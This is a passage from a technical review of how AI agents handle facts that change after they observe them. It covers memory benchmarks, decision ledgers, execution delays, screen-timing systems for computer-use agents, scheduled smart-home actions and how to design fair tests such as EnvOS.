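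Adding a memory system didn't reliably help. The benchmark tested five with GPT-4o mini, an older model that scored 8.7 percent by itself. Only LightMem did better, scoring 17.8 percent. When LightMem stored a new remark, its search found the outdated memory in 60.5 percent of cases, but it marked only 3.3 percent of those memories for updating. When it didn't update a memory, both versions stayed in the store. If a question assumed the old fact, LightMem answered wrong 99 percent of the time, even if it had retrieved the new one.

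*STALE* also introduces CUPMem, a memory system that resolves such conflicts when new information arrives. A language model examines the older entries that the new information might affect and labels each one *keep*, *stale*, *replace* or *unknown*. *Unknown* means that the old fact is no longer safe to use but its replacement isn't known. CUPMem also searches beyond the topic of the new remark, so a change of address can lead it to check entries about the user's commute.

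CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. The model rejected none of the false assumptions on its own and about three quarters of them with CUPMem. On practical requests that didn't mention the old fact, it scored only 32 and 43 percent with CUPMem, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system. Marking an entry as stale prevents its use, but the agent still has to recognize that the broken leg matters when somebody asks about the commute.

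Some of the benchmark's conflicts are also debatable. In one, a user who is used to life in Portland later mentions a desert scorpion in their boot and relentless dry heat. The benchmark treats this as evidence that they no longer live in Portland, but they could be on holiday, so a sensible agent would ask whether they have moved.

### When stale memory is worse than none

An agent that can't keep its memory up to date might be better off without it. Sun and Zhang (2026) tested this in *When Memory Lies* with SpatialSTALE, in which an agent has to cross a frozen lake on an eight-by-eight grid. Its memory describes each square as safe ice or a deadly hole. Some squares then change, and the agent gets the current map along with its old memory.

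The researchers compared an agent with no memory, one with all its old memories, and one with a filter. With the filter, the model first compared each memory with the current map, and the software removed those that the model judged to be wrong. The table gives the share of attempts in which GPT-4o fell into a hole, with 250 attempts per figure:

| When and where squares changed | No memory | Unfiltered memory | Filtered memory |
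|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start, scattered | 29.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% |
| Before the start, in clusters | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| During the crossing | 36.8% | 52.4% | 28.4% |

When the changes came in clusters, the agent died more than twice as often with unfiltered memory as with no memory, even though only about 14 percent of the entries were wrong. The fatal attempts lasted 8.5 steps on average and the successful ones 14.5, which suggests the agent walked straight into holes it remembered as safe. It died least often with no memory in this setting, but reached the other side slightly more often with filtered memory (32.8 percent against 28.8). In the other two settings, it died least often with filtered memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 died least often with no memory in all three settings.

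The test was unusually easy for agents without memory because the current map showed every square, so memory could only add errors. Forgetting would hurt an agent much more if it needed information it couldn't currently see.

Filtering also failed to prevent many deaths that had nothing to do with memory. Giving GPT-4o a perfect list of the wrong memories did not detectably improve its success rate. In some runs in the clustered setting, filtering removed nearly all the wrong memories, but the agent still stepped into a hole shown on the map.

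A filter also needs a model that can read the current observation. When the map was an image instead of text, GLM-5.1 marked as stale 4.5 percent of the dangerously wrong memories and 5.0 percent of the correct memories of safe squares. It was apparently not using the image, although it had detected stale entries reliably from text. In a small test with images, filtering did not consistently help any of the models.

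### Notes about a changing workplace

Memory is much more useful when an agent can't see everything it needs. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) introduced ReScopeBench, which gives agents 352 tasks in 18 simulated workplaces, such as booking systems for a cinema and a clinic. The agent has to find out where things are and which rules apply, and it can save what it learns for later tasks. A limited budget stops it from exploring everything again each time.

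Without any announcement, the workplaces change 26 times in total. A folder may move, a permission may pass to someone else or a rule may be different from one task to the next. Each of the 20 models worked through every series of tasks twice, once with its notes and once with the notes erased after each task. These are the results for three of the best, out of 100:

| Model | Task score, notes erased | Task score, notes kept | Task score right after a change, notes kept | Required updates in notes after that task |
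|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 |

Notes roughly tripled the scores of these models, so erasing them to avoid stale entries would be a bad trade here. But no model recorded more than 37.6 percent of the required updates after the first task that a change affected. (GPT-6 Astra graded the notes, including its own.)

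Some of those updates concerned things that the agent had never learned. To isolate failures to update, Huang and colleagues examined 487 cases in which a model's notes had been correct before the change. The notes contained 21 percent of the new information after the first affected task and 65 percent after the fourth. Throughout, they kept around 90 percent of the old information that was still valid. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because a task doesn't always reveal everything that has changed.

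The agents rarely damaged accurate notes but were slow to correct wrong ones. An agent can find a moved folder and finish its task but leave the old location in its notes, and the task score won't reveal the problem. GPT-5.5 took more steps than usual on the first task after a change, but made slightly fewer attempts to update its notes (0.97 per task, down from 1.08). Software could prompt the agent to correct a note as soon as the agent follows it and finds that it is wrong, before the task ends and the evidence disappears from the context.

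### Conclusions that depend on a changed fact

Correcting an observation does not correct what the agent has concluded from it. Suppose the wholesaler's agent reads on Monday that 142 pumps are in stock. It notes that there are enough for Friday's order of 100 and cancels a delivery from the supplier. On Tuesday the stock falls to 37. If the software replaces the 142 with 37, the context still contains the note that there are enough pumps for Friday's order, and the delivery is still cancelled.

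When an observation goes stale, Concord doesn't revise the summaries, plans or decisions based on it, according to Liu and colleagues. Ding and colleagues likewise find that researchers have studied how to revise a stored entry, but not how to update whatever depends on it.

A spreadsheet does this automatically, because each formula lists the cells it uses. An agent's software could do something similar by storing with each conclusion the observations that led to it:

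| Entry | Based on | After the stock falls to 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 142 pumps in stock | Monday's count | Superseded |
| Enough pumps for Friday's order | Stock and order size | In doubt |
| No delivery needed this week | Enough pumps for Friday | In doubt |
| The supplier's address | The supplier's website | Unaffected |

When an observation changes, the software marks everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly, as in doubt. This is better than marking it as false, because a conclusion may still hold. If the stock had fallen only to 130, there would still be enough for Friday, and once the agent had confirmed this, it could restore the later conclusion without more work. A conclusion may also have other support, such as a second warehouse with 200 pumps. The agent can put off reviewing a doubtful entry until it needs it, as long as nothing acts on the entry before then.

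The agent also needs a record of why it took each action. Marking the plan as doubtful doesn't bring back the cancelled delivery. The agent has to find out that it cancelled the order because of the old count, then place the order again. Ding and colleagues argue that effects outside the agent should stay traceable to the stored information that authorized them.

These links cover only the reasoning that the software recorded. Nobody would have stored a link between a user's cycling and the state of their leg, so when the user reports a broken leg, the system has to infer the connection, as CUPMem does. If it infers too few connections, the agent may suggest a bike ride anyway, but if it infers too many, the agent has to ask again about much of what it already knew about the user. Grouping facts that change together, such as the settings in a software release, as advised earlier, also causes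 unnecessary rechecking when the groups are too broad.

### Superseding an entry instead of deleting it

When a fact changes, a memory system can delete the old entry or mark it as superseded. A superseded address might look like this:

```json
{
  "fact": "customer's address is 12 Mill Lane",
  "source": "order form",
  "observed_at": "2026-02-03",
  "status": "superseded",
  "superseded_at": "2026-11-20",
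  "superseded_by": "note-88"
}
```

Keeping the old entry lets the agent answer questions about the past, such as where it sent a parcel in March. The agent can also restore the entry if the update turns out to be a mistake or the fact changes back. For example, a user whose leg has healed may start cycling again. The software can also use the old entry to find the conclusions that depended on it.

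An agent can also restore an old fact by accident. If it deletes the Mill Lane address and later reads an invoice from March, it may save the address again as if it were new. The software can match the address to one it has already replaced if the superseded entry is still in the store.

But the agent shouldn't see superseded entries in ordinary use. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small open models four numbered statements at a time and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. In one version, the four were the current fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the outdated fact took the place of one of the unrelated statements:

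| Model | Current fact and three unrelated statements | Current fact, outdated fact and two unrelated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% correct | 44.6% correct |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% correct | 87.8% correct |

In all 50 cases where adding the outdated fact led to a wrong answer, the model answered with the outdated fact. In a related test, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 45 to 32 percent when the search returned about 34 statements instead of four, even though the current fact was always among them.

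The outdated facts in this benchmark are often true in the real world. For example, one statement correctly gives Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one replaces him with Thomas Kyd. The models may therefore have favored the outdated facts because they learned them in training. Training would not create the same bias toward an old stock figure, and larger models may make the error less often.

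Poikarayil and colleagues suggest that memory systems should mark superseded facts as inactive and keep the record of where they came from. Ordinary code can then leave inactive entries out of search results unless the question is about the past. But if a user asks the agent to forget something private, the software should delete the entry and any summaries that repeat it, because an entry marked inactive would still contain the information.

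## Acting when the effect comes later than the decision

A conditional write catches a late change only if the system can compare and write at the moment of action. Many decisions take effect hours later, in places where software cannot make that comparison. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant at 13:05 where to have dinner at 20:30. The assistant picks Lovage Corner, the highest-rated restaurant within walking distance. Its district, Bellhaven, gets its electricity from the Gorran substation. At 18:40 the grid operator announces urgent work there that will cut the power from 19:50, so the restaurant will have to close. The choice was right at 13:05, and no check then could have revealed the problem.

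### The freshness ceiling

The time between deciding on an action and the moment it takes effect is the *execution gap*. It adds to the age that an observation already has at the decision:

age at action = age at decision + execution gap

In the wholesaler's case, a five-minute execution gap increased the stock count's age from four hours and 50 minutes to four hours and 55 minutes.

For a fact with a constant change rate λ, the survivor function splits in the same way:

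P(fact still holds at action) = e^(−λ × age at decision) × e^(−λ × execution gap)

Re-checking immediately before the decision reduces the age at decision to zero and raises the first factor to 1, but leaves the second unchanged. The chance that the fact still holds can therefore never exceed e^(−λ × execution gap), however carefully the agent checks beforehand. Merimi and colleagues call this limit the *freshness ceiling*. For a gap of seven hours, it works out as follows:

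| Average time between changes | Reading was 5 hours old at the decision | Reading was new at the decision (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 30% | 50% |
| 30 days | 98% | 99% |

Re-checking the fast-changing fact helps a lot but still leaves only an even chance that it holds when the action takes effect. If a decision depends on several facts that change independently, their rates of change add up. After a re-check, the chance that a single slower-changing fact still holds when the action takes effect is at most 99 percent, and the chance that ten such facts all hold is at most 91 percent.

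The formula assumes that changes come without warning and don't reverse. If the grid operator had announced the works that morning, a search at 13:05 could have found the notice. A road that closes after the decision may also reopen before the user sets out, so the chance that it is open then can be above the ceiling.

When changes do come without warning, the agent can decide later, which shortens the gap between decision and effect, or it can keep receiving updates after it decides. Updates help only until the *revision deadline*, the last moment when the agent can change its choice, which is 19:00 in the restaurant example. Suppose the relevant fact changes every 10 hours on average and the agent hears of every change before the deadline. The only changes it can't respond to are those in the last hour and a half, and a fact that holds at 19:00 has an 86 percent chance of still holding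 at 20:30.

### A record of open decisions

To get late news to the right decision, software needs to know which decisions are still open and what each one depends on. Merimi and colleagues store this in a *decision ledger*. A shortened entry for the dinner might look like this:

```json
{
  "choice": "Lovage Corner",
  "alternative": "Red Bistro",
  "decided_at": "2026-10-13T13:05",
  "revise_by": "2026-10-13T19:00",
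  "takes_effect_at": "2026-10-13T20:30",
  "evidence": "rated 4.6, 9-minute walk, Bellhaven district",
  "background": [
    "Bellhaven is also known as the Chime Green",
    "the Gorran substation supplies Bellhaven",
    "tram line T12 stops in Bellhaven"
  ],
  "watch_for": [
    "Lovage Corner closes or stops taking walk-ins",
    "power cut in Bellhaven (Chime Green) or at the Gorran substation"
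  ]
}
```

The model fills in the last field, *watch conditions*, when it makes the decision. There the model describes events that would spoil the plan and names everything the plan depends on. It leaves out the tram because this user will walk.

When a new notice appears, a program compares it with the open entries and attaches it to the three that match best, without calling the model. At an entry's revision deadline, the model reads the entry and its notices, then either keeps the choice or switches to the alternative. If the entry has no notices, the choice stands and the model isn't called.

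This process can fail in two ways: the news may not reach the decision, or the model may misjudge it. The paper separates them in a formula for accuracy:

A = (1 − π) × K + π × [ρ × S + (1 − ρ) × L]

Here π is the share of decisions that should change, and K is the chance that the model keeps a decision that should stand. For decisions that should change, ρ is the chance that the decisive notice arrives, S is the chance that the model switches when it arrives, and L is the chance that the model switches without it.

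Suppose half of all decisions should change, and K is 90 percent, ρ is 80 percent, S is 95 percent and L is 5 percent. Accuracy is then 83.5 percent. Delivering every decisive notice would raise it to 92.5 percent. But if the agent can do that only by also delivering many irrelevant notices, and K falls to 70 percent as a result, accuracy is 82.5 percent, slightly lower than at the start.

### What happened when news arrived

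Merimi and colleagues tested the ledger on three sets of invented decisions about dinners, train journeys, hikes and similar plans. The software keeps every choice when no later news arrives, so accuracy in that condition necessarily equalled the share of decisions that should stand, which was 45.5, 36 and 50 percent in the three sets. These figures are a baseline, not evidence about the models.

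The hardest set had 128 decisions, half of which should change. The decisive notice might name the restaurant, its district, the district's other name or the substation. The table compares what the program matched notices against:

| Notices matched against | Decisive notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no news) | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
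| Name of the chosen option | 25% | 62.5% | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| Request and evidence | 62% | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| The same, plus all background facts | 100% | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| The same, plus watch conditions only | 92% | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| No matching (every notice delivered) | 100% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

When a decisive notice arrived, all three models switched at least 90 percent of the time. Claude's accuracy therefore rose as a larger share of notices was delivered, but the other two models gained little because they also dropped many sound decisions.

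Matching against all the background facts delivered irrelevant news, such as a fault at a different substation that powers the tram. Of 96 notices designed to cause such false matches, this method delivered 89, while the watch conditions delivered 20. This mattered most for Ministral, the weakest of the three.

To examine judgment separately, the researchers gave each model exactly the notices that concerned its decision. The table shows how often it kept a choice that should stand, with 16 decisions per figure:

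| News about the chosen option | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disruption that starts after the activity | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| A disruption that ends before the activity | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless news | 100% | 69% | 50% |
| A disruption to something the user doesn't need | 100% | 62% | 25% |

The weaker models tended to react to the announcement of a disruption without checking whether it overlapped with the plan. For example, a power cut that ends at 17:00 should not affect dinner at 20:30, but both models rejected every option with this kind of disruption, even though the prompt had told them to ignore changes outside the time of the activity.

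Ordinary code can compare the times instead. On another set of 75 decisions, the researchers dropped notices about changes that started after the activity had ended. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 85.3 to 92.0 percent, although a difference this small could be due to chance. Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol, which already scored 97.3 and 98.7 percent, didn't benefit. A fuller version of the rule would also drop notices about changes that end before the activity starts.

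Claude wrote all the watch conditions in these comparisons. In a simpler set, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote its own and reached 62.7 percent accuracy, compared with 71.8 percent when the program matched notices against the request and evidence alone. That difference could also be due to chance, but it gives no reason to expect a weak model's watch conditions to help.

The news streams were synthetic, with short notices, exact times and only two options per decision. The ledger always contained the fact linking the restaurant to the substation, which a real assistant might never have looked up. Real plans also fail much less than half the time. If two dinners in a hundred fall through, an assistant that ignores all later news is right 98 percent of the time, and one that drops sound plans as readily as Ministral did could easily do worse. Most real plans would have no alarming news about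 them, which would limit the damage, but an operator should measure how often the model abandons sound plans before letting it revise them on its own. The ledger also treats every notice as true, so a false report could cancel a good plan. Merimi and colleagues recommend verifying sources and, for important decisions, asking the user.

### Predicting the state at the moment of action

When the execution gap lasts only seconds, new information may not arrive before the agent acts. The agent can instead predict how the state will have changed by then. This works best for changes that its own earlier actions will cause.

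Control engineers have used this idea since 1957, when Otto Smith proposed the *Smith predictor*. Suppose a heater warms water at one end of a long pipe, and the water takes 30 seconds to reach the sensor at the other end. A controller that relies only on the sensor will keep raising the heat for 30 seconds after the water at the heater is warm enough. The Smith predictor runs a model of the heater, and the controller acts on the model's estimate of the current temperature there. When a measurement arrives, the controller compares it with the model's estimate for 30 seconds earlier and corrects for any difference.

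*Control compensation based on upper bound delay in networked control systems* explains that the method works well when the engineer knows the process and the delay, but less well when the model is wrong or the delay varies a lot. *Multi-layer Predictor Feedback Design for Nonlinear Integro-Differential Equations with State-dependent Input Delays* (2026) reviews later designs that can handle delays that vary over time or depend on the system's state. This matters for language models because their response times vary.

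Robots that run on large models use a simpler form of prediction. Such a robot can carry out one batch of movements while its model works out the next, but the model then plans from a position that the robot has already left. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, add the movements that the robot has yet to make to its current position:

position at execution = current position + movements already committed

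Suppose a robot's arm is at 10 cm and has to reach 18 cm. While the model computes its next movement, the arm will complete two earlier ones of 3 cm and 2 cm. If the model plans from 10 cm, it will output a movement of 8 cm, and the arm will end up at 23 cm. If it plans from the arm's predicted position of 15 cm, it will output the correct movement of 3 cm.

Existing models relied mainly on the camera image, so supplying the predicted position wasn't enough. Tang and colleagues therefore trained the models on examples that paired one image with several later positions and the correct movements for each, so they had to use the position. In simulation, this improved accuracy by up to 30.5 percent over a robot that planned from its old position. On real hardware, the robot reacted up to 11.8 times as fast as one that stopped moving while its model computed, and it could play table tennis with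 a person. Much of the speedup comes from moving while computing, and the prediction keeps the movements accurate.

The image is still old, however. *EagleVLA* (2026) points out that predicting the robot's own position does not account for changes in its surroundings, and that the method becomes less effective as the delay grows. *FutureRTC* (2026) tries to account for those changes by also predicting what the camera will see. Similarly, the wholesaler's agent can subtract its own pending orders from the stock but can only estimate what other customers will buy.

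### Adding pending actions to the state

An agent can also keep track of its pending actions without predicting their results. In a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A delay breaks this rule, because the last state the agent observed doesn't include the effects of what it has done since. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual repair for a constant delay of Δ steps, which is to combine the last observed state s with the actions whose outcomes the agent has not yet seen:

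x = (s, a₁, …, a_Δ)

This *augmented state* contains everything the agent can know at that point that is relevant to what happens next. The process is again an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard methods for finding the best policy apply.

When the state is augmented with the actions still waiting to take effect, the number of possible states grows exponentially with the delay. With 100 states, four actions and a delay of five steps, there are 100 × 4⁵, or 102,400, augmented states. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) notes that learning therefore takes more data as the delay increases. Predicting the current state avoids this growth, but the result depends on how accurate the prediction is.

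A language-model agent doesn't have to learn a separate response to each combination, so it can use a written list of pending actions. Suppose the wholesaler's agent orders 50 pumps from a supplier and the stock system takes ten minutes to register the order. If the agent sees only "37 in stock", it may order another 50. The software around the model could instead show it "37 in stock at 13:00; 50 ordered at 13:02, not yet included". The software should remove the note about the order once the stock system registers it, or the agent will count the same 50 pumps twice.

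### Screens that change while the agent reasons

A *computer-use agent* operates ordinary applications by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. It usually takes a screenshot, reasons about it, acts, waits for a fixed time and then takes another. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) identifies two timing errors that result from this cycle.

A *stale action* was valid when the screenshot was taken but is no longer valid when the agent carries it out, for instance because a button has moved. A *premature observation* is a screenshot taken before the application has finished responding to the last action. It may show a half-loaded page, which the agent then uses to plan its next step. Longer waits prevent premature observations but waste time and may cause the agent to miss brief messages. The official agent scripts for OSWorld, a common test with desktop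 applications, use waits that range from zero to ten seconds.

NightWatch, the system introduced in the paper, adds a small model that watches the screen while the main model works. When enough of the screen changes, the small model answers fixed questions about it, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the button the agent wants to click is still there. It gives each answer a probability, and ordinary code compares these with thresholds to choose between three interventions:

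- While the main model is reasoning, the code can interrupt it and start the step again from a new screenshot.
- Just before an action, it can cancel the action if the target has gone.
- After an action, it can take the next screenshot as soon as the screen has settled.

In a color-matching game, for example, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. The small model put the probability that the target had gone at 97 percent, so the code canceled the click, which would have landed on orange.

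A page can be still for a moment in the middle of loading, so a still screen has not necessarily settled. The researchers trained the small model on recordings and labeled a screen as settled only if nothing significant changed during the next second.

They ran 100 OSWorld tasks three times each, with MiMo-V2.6-Flash as the main model:

| Measure | Fixed waits | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66.3% | 68.0% |
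| Time per task outside the main model's reasoning | 197 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Total time per task | 666 seconds | 615 seconds |
| Steps based on a premature observation | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Steps with a stale action | 17.4% | 8.3% |

Total time falls by only 8 percent, because the agent spends most of it reasoning. The stale actions are also less serious than they look, because the researchers counted an action as stale if anything significant on the screen changed between the screenshot and the action. When they counted only changes at the target, the rate was 1.2 percent with fixed waits and 0.8 percent with NightWatch.

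On 49 web tasks with pages that keep changing, such as live dashboards and games, completion rose from 39.5 to 44.2 percent with MiMo, a gain about the size of the usual variation between runs. It stayed at 34.7 percent with a smaller main model, Qwen3.8-27B. The effect on wrong clicks was clearer, as the check before each action cut the share of targeted actions whose target had changed from 15.9 to 3.6 percent.

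In 21 of these 49 tasks, the agent failed every time with or without NightWatch. In those tasks it spent 9.1 seconds per step generating text, and the message or game piece it needed often changed sooner than that. The freshness ceiling explains why better-timed screenshots couldn't help. If a target moves every five seconds on average and the agent needs 9.1 seconds to respond, the target has at most a 16 percent chance of still being there. Such tasks need a faster model, or a program that the agent writes in advance to react on its own.

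### Scheduled actions that need confirming later

An agent can also create an execution gap deliberately, by scheduling an action. A user might ask a smart-home agent to turn off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes. The agent reads the remaining time and schedules the command for when the cycle should end. If someone then pauses the dishwasher, the lights will turn off before it finishes.

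*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home in which a successful scheduling request confirms only that the system has stored the commands. If a command later fails, the agent gets no error message. The researchers chose this design because devices in real homes can also change between scheduling and execution, so a system can't confirm in advance that a command will work.

The missing message matters because agents depend heavily on error messages to correct themselves. When they controlled devices directly, more than 40 percent of the successful attempts included recovery from an invalid command. When they scheduled commands, they got no such message, and telling them to review the schedule before and after execution helped little. They recovered from at most 18.5 percent of their errors in tasks that depended on one device finishing, and from none in tasks that required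 coordinating several devices. When the system immediately told them that their commands had failed, they recovered in 55 to 67 percent of cases.

These experiments used models from 2025, but *Words to World* found similar problems with newer ones in a modified version of SimuHome. Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code did best, meeting every time requirement in 10 of 15 tasks. The same model did worse in two other agent programs, Pi and Hermes, so the software around the model also affects the result. Agents in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex often scheduled commands successfully but failed to get the device into the required state, or the room to the right temperature, by the deadline. Agents in Hermes sometimes never scheduled the commands they needed.

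An average score can hide these failures. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code averaged 93.6 percent across all the smart-home tasks, because a missed deadline removes only part of a task's score.

Seo and colleagues treat immediate notice of failure as an upper bound, because a real home may have no way to detect every failed command. But ordinary code could detect failures for many commands. When the agent schedules the kitchen lights to go off at 18:30, it could also record the expected state, "kitchen lights off", and a time to check it, such as 18:31. The software would check the lights at that time and call the agent only if they were still on. It could also check a condition just before running the command, such as whether the dishwasher has finished, and call the agent if it hasn't.

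When to check depends on how quickly the action works. A light responds at once, but a heater may need half an hour to warm a room, so a temperature reading after one minute is too early to show whether it worked. If the room has to be warm by 19:00, a check at 19:00 would find a failure too late to fix it. The software should check soon after the scheduled start that the heater is running, and again at 18:45 that the temperature is rising fast enough. The agent should also store the schedule's identifier with the plan, so that if the user decides to stay out for the evening, it can find the heating command and cancel it before it runs.

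## Testing whether an agent notices that the world has changed

When a test fails an agent for reserving pumps that the warehouse no longer has, the agent may have missed a change. But the test software may have changed the stock at the wrong moment, failed to deliver the first figure to the model, or graded a correct reservation as wrong. To be fair, testers have to rule out these explanations before they blame the agent.

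### A procedure for a fair test

A test of the wholesaler's agent could run as follows:

1. The agent looks up the stock and reads 142. The software logs that this text reached the model.
2. When the agent sends a later request, the software lowers the stock to 37. It does this once and changes nothing else.
3. The stock system stays readable, so a re-check would return 37. The task also stays solvable, for instance because a second warehouse has 200 pumps.
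4. The agent commits to an action, such as reserving 100 pumps.
5. The grader reads the order system's records and compares the reservation with the stock at that moment.

If the change happens before step 1, the agent reads the new value, 37, from the start. It will probably act correctly, and the test will credit it with noticing a change it never had to notice. If the change happens after the reservation, the grader may penalize an action that was right when the agent took it. If the old value, 142, never reaches the model, the agent has no stale observation to rely on, so any mistake has another cause. Tying the change to the agent's requests is safer than using a fixed time, because a change two minutes into the task could come too early for a slow agent and too late for a fast one.

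Testers should discard faulty runs before checking whether the agent succeeded. In early experiments by Kadu and colleagues, who built EnvOS, the software checked for success first and so never checked successful runs for faults. When the researchers re-examined 53 successful runs, they found nine that at least one version of their exclusion rules would have removed.

A rule for discarding runs can also inflate the agent's success rate. In one of those early experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in six of ten runs when the software displayed the current value before the final step. A rule written in advance would have excluded runs in which the model received this display as text but didn't open the matching screenshot. That would have removed three failures, leaving six successes in seven runs. These runs should count because the agent chooses whether to open a screenshot. A provider outage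 is a good reason to discard a run, but running out of allowed steps should count as a failure.

Before testing a model, the tester can run two simple scripts on the same task. The script that rereads the source should pass, and the one that uses the old value should fail. If both pass, the task can't detect when an agent relies on an outdated value.

### Controls

Some runs should contain no relevant change. The software can change nothing, or it can change the stock of hoses when it would otherwise have changed the pumps. An agent fails this control if it drops a sound order because something unrelated changed.

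A re-check in one of these runs isn't necessarily a mistake. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents identical text in the changed and unchanged versions of a task until they had chosen what to check. An agent can't tell the versions apart before it chooses, so the sensible choice is the same in both. Re-checking a four-hour-old stock figure may have been worthwhile even if it returns 142 again.

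To penalize constant re-checking, the test also needs cases where re-checking is unreasonable given what the agent already knows. For example, the stock figure might be ten seconds old, or the agent might need the Earth's radius. Reading the source again in these cases uses resources for almost no benefit.

The tester also has to show that the agent could have found the change. In BlindToChange, Phukan and colleagues' direct questions about deaths serve this purpose. At low reasoning effort with its provider's search tool, Qwen3.7-Max recognized only 21 percent of the deaths even when asked directly, so its failures on requests that didn't mention a death are weak evidence of whether it thought to look.

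However, every question in that benchmark concerns a real change, so it can measure whether an agent stops recommending people who have died, but not whether the agent spends too long checking people who are alive.

### Clinic bookings in EnvOS

EnvOS follows this procedure in a simulated office. In its clinic task, the agent has at most 48 actions to find a suitable appointment using email, a calendar and a booking portal. The portal first shows where a session will take place. When the agent opens the booking form, the software changes the session's location without announcing it. An agent that reopens the original page will see the new location.

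Kadu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the same 16 tasks under three conditions:

| What appeared before the agent confirmed | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to verify the session, with a link to its page | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, with the current location | 15 of 16 |

The agent followed the link in only one of the 16 runs with a reminder alone. Showing the location may have helped because it contradicted what the agent remembered or because it saved the agent a few steps. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. In three control runs, an unrelated session moved instead, and the agent succeeded in all three.

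Because each task ran under every condition, the researchers could compare results task by task. In 13 tasks, the agent succeeded with the location but failed with only the reminder. The opposite never happened, and the other three tasks had the same result both ways. If showing the location made no difference, each of the 13 would have been equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split this one-sided would then be:

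p = 2 × (1/2)¹³ = 0.00024

The paper contains twelve such tests, and the more tests researchers run, the more likely it is that at least one appears significant by chance. The *Holm correction* accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on. The corrected p-value for the clinic result is 0.0029, still far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

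### Insurance claims in EnvOS

In the insurance task, the agent has to approve the right amount for a claim:

approved amount = the smaller of (claim − deductible) and the current policy limit

Suppose a customer claims $900 with a deductible of $100, and the policy limit falls from $1,000 to $600 after the agent reads it. The right amount is $600, but an agent that relies on the old limit will approve $800. The system accepts either figure, so no error message appears.

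Three models worked through ten of these tasks, with and without a display of the current policy before approval:

| Model | Nothing extra | Current policy shown again |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Without the display, Opus 5 opened the policy again after the change in all ten runs, while Sonnet 5 did so in only one. With the display, Sonnet did so in nine. The p-value for Sonnet's improvement is 0.0078, which meets the threshold the researchers had set in advance for this experiment. Correcting for all twelve tests raises it to 0.078, which misses the threshold. The researchers chose that set of twelve after seeing the insurance results, so the correction is a cautious additional check. Sonnet's improvement is probably real, but someone should repeat the experiment with more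 tasks. Gemini's gain didn't reach the threshold even without the correction.

Opus 5 checked every insurance policy but failed every clinic booking without help. The insurance instructions, unlike the clinic instructions, mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have prompted the agent to look again. Ten successes are also too few to establish that an agent is reliable, since one that fails a quarter of its tasks would still pass ten in a row about 6 percent of the time.

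EnvOS recorded how often agents returned to a source but didn't include this in their scores. An agent could therefore re-read every page without lowering its score, as long as it finished within its action limit. Every run in the main comparisons also contained a relevant change, so the comparisons measured the effect of showing the current value, not how much harder the change made the task.

### Testing the grader

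Kadu and colleagues also tested their grading software on damaged records of finished runs. For example, someone might alter a log so that the change appears to come before the agent's first reading. A good grader should not count that run, even if the final booking looks correct.

Other AI models designed these cases. GPT-6 worked from excerpts of the rules, without seeing the code, and the researchers then built the records it described. An agent running Gemini both designed its cases and wrote the program that produced them:

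| Designer | Damaged records caught | Damaged records accepted | Sound records accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 24 of 26 | 0 of 26 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini | 25 of 39 | 12 of 39 | 13 of 16 |

In the remaining cases, the grader neither caught the damage nor accepted the record. The researchers dispute 19 of Gemini's expected answers but kept its original labels in their results. A simple program that checked only the raw logs caught 4 of Gemini's 39 damaged records.

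A third set shows why a grader should work from raw evidence. One part of EnvOS re-graded old runs but kept some of the conclusions stored in their records, and it accepted all 18 damaged records. Another part used the raw logs to decide whether each run was valid, and it rejected 14.

Simple checks are still useful. In a separate comparison, a 108-line script caught a duplicate approval that the full grader had accepted. The grader's rule required at least one approval instead of exactly one. During development, the researchers found 11 defects in their system, seven of them in code that had already graded a model's run.

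### STT-Arena

EnvOS tests whether an agent catches one silent change. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether agents can rebuild a plan that a change has ruined. Each of its 227 tasks has a *trigger*, a condition that changes the environment or the available tools partway through.

In one example, an agent has to ship insulin to a clinic. After the truck has left, an emergency shortens the clinic's opening hours, and the delivery deadline moves from 17:00 to 10:00. The agent has to cancel the first delivery, choose a faster vehicle and plan a direct route. Other changes include a hotel booking that times out and a customs rule that closes a border crossing.

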